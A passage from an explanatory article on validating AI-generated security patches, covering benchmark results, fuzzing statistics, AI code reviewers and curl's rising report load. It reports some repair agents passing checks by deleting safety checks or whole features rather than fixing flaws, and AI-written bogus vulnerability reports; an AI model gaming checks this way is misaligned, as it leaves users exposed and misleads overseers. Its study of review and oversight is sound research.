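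*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to grade machine-generated patches. Its benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. Three repair tools, each run with two models from 2025, made five attempts per model at every vulnerability. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the attack and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of these patches (42.3 percent) failed the developers' new tests.

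One example comes from PHP, a programming language for websites. Its `range()` function produces a list of evenly spaced values, but the call `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text, caused a crash. Under PHP's rules, the function should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. A repair tool added a check that rejects any such mixture with an error message. The patch stopped the crash and passed every existing test, but it would break any program that relies on the conversion. It failed the developers' new test, which checks for the ten expected numbers.

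Just over half of the 1,250 failures broke a documented rule in this way. Most of the others changed a different function from the one the developers had changed. Yu and colleagues counted these as missing the root cause, which is harsh because a good fix can sometimes be in a different function.

The developers' tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests in pull requests often check for one specific change and may reject other valid solutions. giovannigatti found five such tests in his own benchmark, and correcting them raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points. The true share of wrong patches in PVBench may therefore be somewhat below 42 percent.

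Some wrong patches still passed. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 remaining patches with the developers' fixes by hand. They judged that 1,266 were equivalent and 264 worked but were slower or harder to follow. The other 172 got around a safety check without repairing anything, for instance by deleting the check or reserving far more memory than the program needs.

The errors were also concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 28 percent of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic checks was wrong, whichever tool and model had written it, and for 31 percent every such patch was right. Similar patches from two agents for the same flaw are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if the agents' errors were independent.

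The easiest lesson for a maintainer to apply from PVBench is to ask for the expected result along with the proof of concept. The expected result may take only one line to write, but someone has to know what it should be.

### Current agents under stricter checks

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with newer models. It gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects, including only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions active at the crash. So an agent that just adds a check where the program failed would usually be wrong.

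They also guarded against memorised answers. On an older benchmark built from public vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' original fixes, which the models had probably seen in training. For PatchBench, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, and the share of near-copies fell to almost zero.

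For each flaw, the researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program for ten minutes along the path of the original attack and ten minutes more broadly. This gave them a set of related attacks and a set of harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every attack and pass the project's tests. On the harmless inputs, it had to cause no sanitizer errors and give the same output as a correct fix that the researchers had prepared by hand.

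The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, stopped the original attack in 97.2 percent of cases and all the related attacks in 81.7 percent. Only 59.2 percent of its patches also preserved the program's behaviour. On average across all 11 agents, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original attack and 45.3 percent passed the full set of checks.

The next table puts the three experiments side by side, with percentages recalculated as counts where necessary.

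| Experiment | Stopped the original attack | Passed further automatic checks | Still right after experts read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, one 2025 model | 73 | 44 after fuzzing, 12 after differential testing | 5 (7%) |
| Yu and colleagues, all tools | 2,952, which also passed existing tests | 1,702 after the developers' new tests | 1,530 (52%) |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | 207 | 174 after related attacks, 126 after behaviour checks | 117 (57%) |

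The last column gives the share of patches in the first column that were right. The rise from 7 to 57 percent suggests that agents have improved a great deal, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because the experiments used different vulnerabilities and different standards. For flaws as hard as those in PatchBench, a patch that stops the original attack is still only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

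Shen and colleagues also found that, on average, 95.7 percent of patches caused no new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, but only 79.9 percent passed the project's tests and 75.5 percent gave the right output. This suggests that patches seldom add new memory errors but often change what the program does.

Few projects compare outputs when they test a security patch. Without that comparison, about 144 of the best agent's patches would have passed. The comparison caught 18 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 18 were wrong. They also found, by reading the patches, about nine more that had passed every check but left part of the cause in place. In total, about 27 of the 144 patches were wrong, or 19 percent. Team Atlanta, using weaker checks on more typical flaws, found almost the same error rate for the best agents, about 20 percent.

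In about half of its failures, the best agent placed a check close to the crash. One case from the older benchmark involved a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack the arguments of a call into a list when there are 15 or more, but a wrong constant made it sometimes leave 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then read an ordinary value as if it were a list. Codex added a check at that point, in the code for assigning to part of a string. The same mistake could still cause an invalid read through the code for arrays. If the first argument happened to be a list, the program continued with the wrong arguments and gave no error.

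Other patches removed the code that crashed. An agent fixed an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. The attack then failed because the feature no longer existed.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks. The share of attacks an agent stops is a poor guide for choosing one. An agent based on GPT-5 stopped 96.2 percent of the original attacks and solved 42.3 percent of the tasks, while one based on Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped only 77.9 percent and solved 44.1 percent.

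A project that receives a new patch has no correct fix to compare it with, which is the main obstacle to copying this method. It can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but a correct patch is supposed to change some behaviour, so somebody has to decide which differences are intended. If a patch changes the output for three harmless files out of 10,000, checking those three files is probably quicker than working out the same effects from the code.

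### Would maintainers merge a change that passes the tests?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 machine-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

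The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used that rate as the standard for a good change. Even by that standard, roughly half of the machine-written changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

"Half" is too high an estimate of how many passing patches are faulty, because some rejections had nothing to do with safety. Maintainers complained about verbose code and breaches of project conventions, as well as changes that broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Among the newer models, more of the complaints concerned code quality. The benchmark consists of ordinary bugs, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. They had no chance to respond to comments, and METR doesn't claim that they would fail with better instructions.

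The reason for a rejection makes little difference to review capacity. A correct patch that the maintainer won't merge takes as much reading as one they accept, and it usually leads to a second round of review. If half of the patches that pass the tests need more work, a project that receives 40 such patches has 20 to discuss or rewrite.

Maintainers approved only 68 percent of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Human approval is inconsistent, so some of the disagreement between automatic checks and reviewers is due to that inconsistency.

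### What does a clean fuzzing run mean?

Suppose that a fuzzer runs the patched image library 100 million times and never sees a crash. Let p be the chance that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

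(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 million runs without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million runs would fail. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 2,000 runs per second, 100 million runs take about 14 hours.

In this bound, n should include only the runs that tested the patch. If 100 million inputs went into the program but only 1,000 reached the changed lines, the bound for inputs that reach those lines is 3 in 1,000. A report of a clean fuzzing run should therefore give the number of runs that reached the change. Aiming the fuzzer also helps. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, ten minutes of fuzzing along the path of the original attack typically produced 33 new attacks on a flaw, compared with four from ten minutes of general fuzzing.

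Second, the bound holds only for the mix of inputs the fuzzer generates. A patch might leave a hole that opens only when a four-byte field in the file has one particular value. The field has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer that fills it at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding the hole in 100 million runs. At the same speed, it would need more than two months to have a 95 percent chance. An attacker who reads the code sees which value is needed and puts it in the first file.

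VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic, that fuzzers had run the faulty code in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, five million times without triggering a flaw that had been there for 16 years. Claude Mythos Preview found it by reasoning about the code. Five million clean runs imply a failure rate below about 6 in 10 million. That bound may well have held for the fuzzers' inputs, but FFmpeg was still vulnerable.

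Anthropic has also run its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Google says the service now attaches machine-generated patches to some of its reports. One of those models, Mythos Preview, tried roughly 7,000 entry points once each and caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes. Many of these crashes may be harmless, but they occurred in software that fuzzers already test, when a model chose the inputs instead.

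### The chance of discovering something new

The 3/n rule uses only the number of runs. A fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches, which shows whether it is still reaching new ones. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compared fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species. If the ecologist keeps finding species new to the survey, there are probably many more to find, but if every animal now belongs to a species already recorded, the survey is nearly complete.

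For a fuzzer, a "species" is a piece of code that an input can reach, or a bug that it can trigger. The chance that the next input finds a new bug can't be larger than the chance that it finds something new of any kind. Böhme estimates the second chance with a formula named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

estimated chance of a discovery = (number of species seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

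If a fuzzer has made 100 million runs and reached 50 pieces of code exactly once, the estimated risk is 5 in 10 million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can also project how much the risk would fall if the fuzzer ran longer.

The formula can go badly wrong in software, because pieces of code are rarely independent. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example. After 99 runs, a fuzzer has seen four pieces of code exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run then enters a long, rarely used branch and reaches more than a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

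They count runs instead of pieces of code. They divide the number of runs that reached at least one piece of code no other run reached by the total number of runs, which gives 3 in 100 in the example. On eight real programs, the new estimate's typical error was a fifth of the old estimate's error. A tester who waited for the old estimate to fall below a chosen limit would have wasted seven times as much computing.

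Both estimates depend on the fuzzer's mix of inputs, as the 3/n rule does, and they assume that this mix stays the same. Most modern fuzzers change the mix as they run, because they keep inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that the remaining risk can't be estimated directly for such fuzzers, and proposes the chance of a discovery as an upper bound on that risk.

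The FFmpeg flaw exposes another weakness. A bug in familiar code counts as a new species in theory, but the record contains no trace of it until an input triggers it. When a fuzzer stops reaching new code, it has finished exploring by its own methods, but it may never have tried a dangerous value.

### Crashes are easy to recognise and broken permissions are not

Fuzzing also needs an oracle. For memory errors, the same oracle works for every C program, because none should ever write past the end of a buffer. A sanitizer can check that rule in an image library or a mail server without information about what the program is for.

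Fuzzing can provide only limited evidence about a patch for an access-control flaw, such as the JupyterHub patch that removed the wrong exemption. Whether one customer may open another's invoice, for example, depends on the application. If the permission check is broken, the server returns the invoice as an ordinary page. Nothing crashes, so a fuzzer could request the page repeatedly without recording a fault.

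Some flaws don't cause a crash but still have a visible effect that a test can look for. Iranmanesh and colleagues accept an attack only if it shows such an effect. For an archive library, a test can unpack a crafted archive and look for a file outside the target folder. The same check works for nearly any program that unpacks archives, so someone only has to write it once.

Permissions seldom follow a rule that general, so the project has to write down who may do what. Take a web application with four kinds of user and 200 kinds of request. A script can try all 800 combinations in minutes, but someone who knows the application must first decide which ones to allow. The project can then run the same test on every later patch with almost no extra work.

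A formal proof has the same limitation, even though it covers every possible input. In the image library, a proof tool could show that the one-line limit, `if (n > 256) n = 256;`, keeps the program from writing more than 768 bytes into the table. The proof would be correct, but a file with 300 colours would still come out garbled. The proof also wouldn't cover the function for animated images unless somebody had included it. A tool also can't always prove that a patched program behaves exactly like a correct one because, as Meta notes, no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

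That one-line patch would pass nearly every check in the first table. The original attack fails, as do variants with 257 or 65,535 colours. Sanitizers and fuzzers find no errors in that function, and pictures with up to 256 colours look the same as before. A test like those in PVBench would catch the mistake if it stored a 300-colour file together with the picture that the library ought to show.

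### AI also makes the checks cheaper

Building a good fuzzing set-up used to take an expert weeks, which most volunteer projects could not spare. In the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model to find remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, a heavily reviewed C library that many programs use to compress data. It did not tell the model how to find them (Trail of Bits, *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, 2026).

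In less than a day, the model built several versions of the library, some with sanitizers, collected starting inputs from the existing tests, and wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points. One harness imitated an operating system that can't accept data as fast as the library sends it, which put the library into states that earlier testing had not explored. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks for the same work.

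The estimate comes from a firm that runs the programme with OpenAI, and nobody did the work by hand for comparison. The model was also looking for new bugs, not checking patches. But once a project has a harness for its file reader, it can reuse that harness on every patch to that code and pay only for the computing time. OpenAI lists reusable harnesses and larger test suites among the results of the first week.

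Trail of Bits also used AI to get around the lack of an oracle. Several projects in the programme implement the same cryptographic standards, so the firm had Codex run them against each other and look for differences. If two libraries give different answers about whether a certificate is valid, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand. The firm found a problem this way in how pyca, a Python cryptography project, handled AES-GCM, a common encryption method. It also found several problems with X.509, the standard format for the certificates that identify websites.

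Comparing implementations works well for cryptography because detailed public standards exist and several groups have implemented them independently. When two libraries give different results, somebody still has to find out which one is wrong, and if both contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. Most applications have no second implementation, so the nearest substitute is the version from before the patch.

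Harnesses that take little effort to produce still carry a risk, because a bad harness also produces clean runs. Shen and colleagues faced this problem with RDKit, a chemistry toolkit. One of its harnesses accepts only files in a strict format and would have rejected every raw input from the fuzzer, so the researchers would have been comparing one error message with another. They had to wrap each input in a minimal valid file.

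A project can test a fuzzing harness by running it on the version that still has the flaw. Suppose the harness finds the flaw every ten minutes on average. If the patch had changed nothing, the chance of running the harness on the patched version for half an hour without finding the flaw would be only about 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. If the harness never finds the flaw in the unpatched version, a week without finding it in the patched version is no evidence that the patch fixes it.

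## Can AI reviewers do part of the work?

Tests and fuzzers detect only failures that somebody has defined beforehand, such as a crash, a wrong output or a broken permission rule. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it, much as a human reviewer would. It could flag the one-line limit in the image library without a test that used a 300-colour file, provided it inferred that the limit leaves 132 bytes of the colour table unread.

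### What the reviewer reads and how it objects

The simplest AI reviewer gets only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. The faults in `if (n > 256) n = 256;` are visible only in the code that later reads the picture and in the animated-image function that the patch doesn't change, so the line looks harmless in a diff.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding tool Codex. Given only the diff, a GPT-5 model found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more of the critical problems with fewer false alarms. OpenAI's earlier code critic, CriticGPT (2024), handled simpler tasks and wasn't practical to deploy.

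Some AI reviewers filter their objections in a second pass. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRGuard, a research tool that does this. An ordinary program first collects the functions that call the changed code, the functions that the changed code calls, and similar functions elsewhere. A model describes what the change does, without judging it, and then proposes possible vulnerabilities, each with an account of who could exploit it and how. A separate call to the model checks every step of each account against the code. If all the steps hold for at least one vulnerability, a fixed rule blocks the change.

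For the image library, the first step should find the animated-image function, because it reads a colour table the same way. The model might then suggest that animated images can still cause an overflow. The second pass would check that the file also controls the count there and that no earlier function limits it.

PRGuard never runs the code it reviews. A reviewer that runs code can test its own objection, for instance by opening a 300-colour file in the patched library, but it then has to run a stranger's program safely. Text inside a submission can mislead either kind of AI reviewer.

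### How many flaws do AI reviewers catch?

The largest test is in the Linux kernel, where a tool called Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the main mailing list and several others. Google engineers built Sashiko, and the Linux Foundation now owns it. In its own description, Sashiko is like a team of specialists in areas such as security, memory handling and concurrency. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026), its lead developer reports that it found 53 percent of 1,000 recent kernel bugs, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier. The 53 percent is a vendor's figure, obtained with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

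The 1,000 bugs used to test Sashiko were all ones that human reviewers had missed. The project page therefore calls the tool in some sense better than people, but the test can't show that, because nobody counted the bugs that people caught and Sashiko would have missed.

Airbnb tested AI reviewers on its own past vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) traced 40 confirmed flaws to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to three models with the same prompt as Airbnb's live review system. GPT-5.5 caught 52 percent of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 18 percent. With only 40 cases, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 38 to 67 percent. GPT-5.5 also judged the answers and may have favoured its own, though Airbnb doesn't sell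 any of the models. All three models now have stronger successors.

Opus 4.7 did badly partly because it opened no files when reviewing 12 of the 40 pull requests. Most of these were tiny, such as a one-line change to a parameter, and security patches are often just as small. All three models missed flaws in business rules, and flaws that a reviewer could spot only by knowing which data fields were confidential. A person from outside the company would probably have missed those too.

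Chen and colleagues' benchmark is closer to security patch review, because it includes 19 fixes from project histories that had left part of a vulnerability open. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, and PRGuard running on the DeepSeek v4-pro model each identified the remaining flaw in 12 of the 19. The paper's main result is that PRGuard identifies 1.38 times as many flaws as CodeRabbit, but that lead comes entirely from 12 other cases, which an earlier run of PRGuard with a different model had discovered. These cases probably favor PRGuard whichever model it uses.

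The benchmark also shows that an AI reviewer can be right to reject a change but give the wrong reason. Across all 31 cases, CodeRabbit blocked 24 changes but named the real flaw in only 16. One change let a user load saved data from somebody else's project. CodeRabbit blocked it over an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets, so an author who fixed only that problem would have left the real flaw in place. CodeRabbit identified 3 of the 14 flaws that consisted of a missing check, and none of the 7 whose evidence was outside the changed files.

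PRGuard had similar trouble with missing checks. It identified the flaw in all 37 cases where a change visibly deleted a protection, but in only three of the seven where Chen and colleagues left one piece out of a real security fix. Maintainers who receive machine-generated patches will see incomplete fixes far more often than visibly deleted protections.

AI reviewers are weaker still at judging whether a correct fix suits the project. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples 600 review discussions about the kernel's memory management and estimates that 60 percent of them involved a choice between workable designs. In one discussion, either of two functions would have cleared a block of memory correctly, but one was faster and the other let other tasks run partway through.

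The researchers then tested whether AI reviewers raised the same choices as the human reviewers. Sashiko did best of the existing tools, with an F1 score of 0.213. F1 combines the share of real issues a reviewer finds with the share of its comments that match a real issue, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. The researchers' own tool, which looks up similar past discussions, scored 0.259. Some of the unmatched comments may have been good points that no human had raised.

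### Does an AI check add to a human one?

Suppose that a maintainer misses 40 percent of faulty patches and an AI reviewer also misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. But some patches would fool almost any reader. If m is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

which is 0.16 + 0.24ρ in this case.

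| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of the maintainer's misses that the AI catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for security patches, but the last column is easier to estimate because it requires only a set of flaws that people have missed. Sashiko's 1,000 bugs are one such set. Airbnb's 40 flaws are presumably another, since Airbnb had merged all of those changes. On this evidence, an AI reviewer catches between a fifth and a half of the flaws that human reviewers miss. That is a substantial gain if people keep reading as carefully as before. If the maintainer relaxes and misses 70 percent of faulty patches, the maintainer and the AI would both miss 28 percent even if their errors were independent, the same share as with a correlation of 0.5 and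 a maintainer who stays careful.

Those tests probably involved mostly human-written code. When a patch is machine-generated, an AI reviewer may make the same errors as the model that wrote it. Two models from one family are trained on much the same data, so both may fail to flag the same dangerous code. For example, Airbnb's test included code that used SnakeYAML, a Java library for reading configuration files. The library has a default setting that can let a malicious file run programs on the server. In three cases GPT-5.5 opened the file containing the dangerous call and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 flagged it reliably. If GPT-5.5 had written that code, a second copy of it would have been a poor choice of reviewer.

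A shared prompt or diagnosis can have the same effect with unrelated models. If the author's note on the image library describes the flaw as a missing limit, the reviewer will check the limit and find that it works. This happened in the FLAWED study, where the AI graders mostly overlooked the kernel's off-by-one error after the researchers told them the faulty fix was correct.

General measurements suggest that models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so better reviewers may also be less independent.

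*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of older models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The 0.77 figure shouldn't go into the table above, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even without a shared blind spot. Models may differ more when reviewing code. A Sashiko maintainer wrote on the kernel mailing list that models vary in the types of bug they spot and the false alarms they raise.

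OpenAI has the most direct evidence on code, because the same underlying model both writes and reviews changes in Codex. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself, and 46 percent of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written pull requests. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer also found a larger share in human-written code, and the gap grew when the reviewer had less computing time. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is about as effective on its own model's code as on human-written code. The differences could mean that the model is slightly worse at finding its own mistakes, or that the bugs left in Codex's code are harder for any reviewer to find. Having models from several developers review the same patches would help to distinguish these explanations.

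A maintainer can take two simple precautions. The first is to review the patch with a model from a different developer than the model that wrote it. The second is to withhold the writing model's explanation until the reviewing model has produced its own analysis of the flaw.

### The cost of a false alarm

Somebody has to check each comment that an AI reviewer makes. Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. A comment is worth making if

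P(correct) × saving > cost of checking + P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

If checking an AI reviewer's comment takes ten minutes, a correct comment saves an hour, and a wrong one wastes another five minutes, then a comment is worth making when it has at least a 23 percent chance of being right. For a comment about a vulnerability that would cause two days of emergency work, a one in 20 chance is enough. But the maintainer spends the ten minutes while much of the saving goes to the software's users, so a tired volunteer can reasonably want a higher threshold.

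Kernel developers have disagreed about how useful Sashiko's reviews are. Its project page gives a false alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, cited a hit rate of about 60 percent on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, who finds the tool too noisy, replied that this rate was per review. A review with one comment about a real bug and four useless comments would count as a hit. Both sides may be right, because a comment can be accurate and still not be worth a developer's time.

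Some of the accurate comments also reach the wrong person. Sashiko reads the surrounding code, so its comments to a patch's author may be about old bugs in nearby code. According to LWN's summary of Exelbierd's findings, most reviews contain no such comments, but those that do often have several. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

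False alarms can damage code as well as waste time. In a comment on LWN, iabervon (2026) pointed out that an author who trusts a wrong objection may alter correct code. A reviewer that catches half the bugs could therefore still make the code worse overall. Gushchin's test didn't measure this effect.

Research has made some progress on reducing false positives. *Learning From Developers* (2026) used ten years of kernel reviews to develop a rule-based checker, and reports a false-positive rate 1.6 times lower. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of 50 complete and correct security fixes, depending on the model.

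Strict filtering can also make AI reviewers miss real problems. Airbnb instructed the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, and to report only findings in which they had at least 70 percent confidence. In about three-quarters of the cases that GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 missed, they reported nothing. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, found a similar pattern on the ReviewBench benchmark. The top entry, Copilot, was right in 87.8 percent of its comments but found only 26 percent of the known problems. GitHub makes both Copilot and ReviewBench, so this result is not independent. A maintainer who sees no comments from such a reviewer has learned little about the patch.

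### Review before a person looks

The best argument for AI review is that authors can use it before they ask a person to review their patch. A developer commenting on LWN (2026) said that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in a recent patch series, including a few small bugs. The developer didn't think maintainers should have to read such reports, but recommended that anyone writing a complex change use them before asking for an overworked maintainer's attention. At OpenAI, many engineers run the Codex reviewer before they share a change. When it comments on a pull request, the author changes the code about half the time, which suggests that the comments often improve the patch. Agents can also repeat a review without tiring anyone. InfoQ describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

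AI reviewers can also sort the queue. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Addy Osmani says that having Claude Code or Codex triage batches of incoming pull requests has changed how he spends his time on his open-source projects. He gives no figures for the queue, and he has since co-written Anthropic's account of its own reviews. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (2026), Gushchin and Brewer argue that review has always limited how fast large open-source projects move, so a tool like Sashiko is more valuable than another code generator. Their argument is plausible, but they built the tool, and before-and-after figures from a volunteer project would be better evidence.

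Some experienced kernel developers already think the benefit is worth the false alarms. Theodore Tso (2026) compared Sashiko to Intel's automatic test service, whose reports developers welcomed as long as they were useful and false alarms were rare. The ext4 file system's developers have decided to treat Sashiko the same way. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI "clearly a useful" tool during a dispute over Sashiko.

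### Approving a change on an agent's word

The benefit of adding an AI reviewer disappears if the human reviewer stops reading the code. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests, seemingly based only on a coding agent's approval, and that this has harmed the code. He now reviews approved changes before anyone merges them and asks for corrections or explanations.

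The word "seemingly" matters because an approval doesn't record how long the reviewer spent reading. Lamb is also describing one project under unusual pressure, but three in four maintainers already use AI tools to help vet contributions, so other projects have the same opportunity to skip the reading. In Lamb's example of what gets lost, several authors sent patches that each added a special case to the way DataFusion plans nested queries, and each patch caused new wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began a general redesign, whereas a reviewer that judges one patch at a time could easily have approved them all.

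Krzysztof Kozlowski raised a similar worry on the kernel mailing list in May. In *Stop false review statements* (2026), he objected that Sashiko had issued a reviewer's statement of oversight, the formal declaration by which a kernel developer vouches for a patch. He argued that a bot can't make such a statement. If it does, a maintainer who counts approvals may believe a second person has read the patch.

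Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that Anthropic's team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of reverted changes or incidents. Claude writes about 90 percent of that team's code. In a product with paid staff watching it, a rise in reverts or incidents may reveal ordinary bugs soon enough. But an incomplete security fix may cause neither until an attacker finds the gap. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

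Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 100 patches arrive, 20 of them are wrong, and each reviewer misses 40 percent of the wrong ones. If a careful maintainer and an independent AI reviewer both check the patches, about three wrong ones get through. If the maintainer instead approves whatever the AI reviewer approves, eight get through, each with two approvals.

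## What happens to a project when patches arrive faster than reviews?

Maintainers have the strongest reason to approve patches based on an AI review alone when they receive more work than they can read. The best public record of this comes from curl, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the numbers on a blog and in a weekly letter. Most of curl's extra work has been vulnerability reports. Pull requests began to rise steeply only around September 2026, but the same few people handle both.

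### From invented reports to real ones

curl began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in April 2019. It received 477 in the first five and a half years, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. About 15 percent described real vulnerabilities and 19 percent ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but the worst of them took only a few minutes to dismiss.

In 2025, language models made worthless reports look serious. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects a report that described a vulnerability in a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happens. By July 2025, about a fifth of submissions were AI-written junk, and the share that were real vulnerabilities had dropped to about 5 percent.

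Curl's security team had seven members, and three or four of them spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others might have only three hours a week for it, so a single false report could use up all of that time. In the week before Stenberg's letter of 20 December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform curl uses for them, and confirmed none.

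The curl project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, to remove the incentive to invent them. It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, but this worked badly, and it returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but that 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities and the invented ones had almost disappeared. When he wrote *The pressure*, before the middle of the year, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

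Better models are the more likely cause of the growing number of good reports. Ending the rewards may have put off some people who made up reports, but it can't explain the increase in good ones. More than twenty other projects, including Django, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

The improvement in report quality added to the work. During most of 2026, about 43 percent of the reports described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly three in five reports called for some kind of change. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer.

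A confirmed vulnerability also needs an advisory, and someone has to find the change that introduced it. According to Stenberg's letters, three confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next curl release on 11 April, 18 on 12 June and 24 on 9 October, a record for one release. curl published all 24 on 14 October and copied the fixes into three older versions, which took 55 separate patches (letter of 16 October). By the letter of 5 December, another 19 were waiting.

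These pending advisories reflect work the team has already done to assess the flaws, and many of the fixes are in the public code. According to daniel.haxx.se, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with 87 in the nearly seven years of its reward programme.

The work also arrives unevenly. In the letter of 24 October, Stenberg describes a stretch of several days with about ten new reports a day. On 5 November, the 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner arrived in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the final verdicts as five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three findings that weren't bugs, and one that had the problem backwards. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still had no fix. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the team put them off until after the 9 December release.

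So far curl has mostly kept up, but with difficulty. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week and was spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife has told him she is worried about his hours, and he has said he might soon have to cut them. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg wrote on his blog that the maintainers could suddenly review waiting pull requests and return to neglected code. This is good evidence that the reports had been crowding out patch review.

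### When a queue stops being stable

Let a be the average number of patches or reports that arrive in a week, and c the number the project can finish in a week when there is always something to do. In the simplest mathematical queue, arrivals come at random, some items take much longer than others, and one reviewer handles them in order. As long as a is smaller than c, the average time from arrival to decision, W, is

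W = 1/(c − a).

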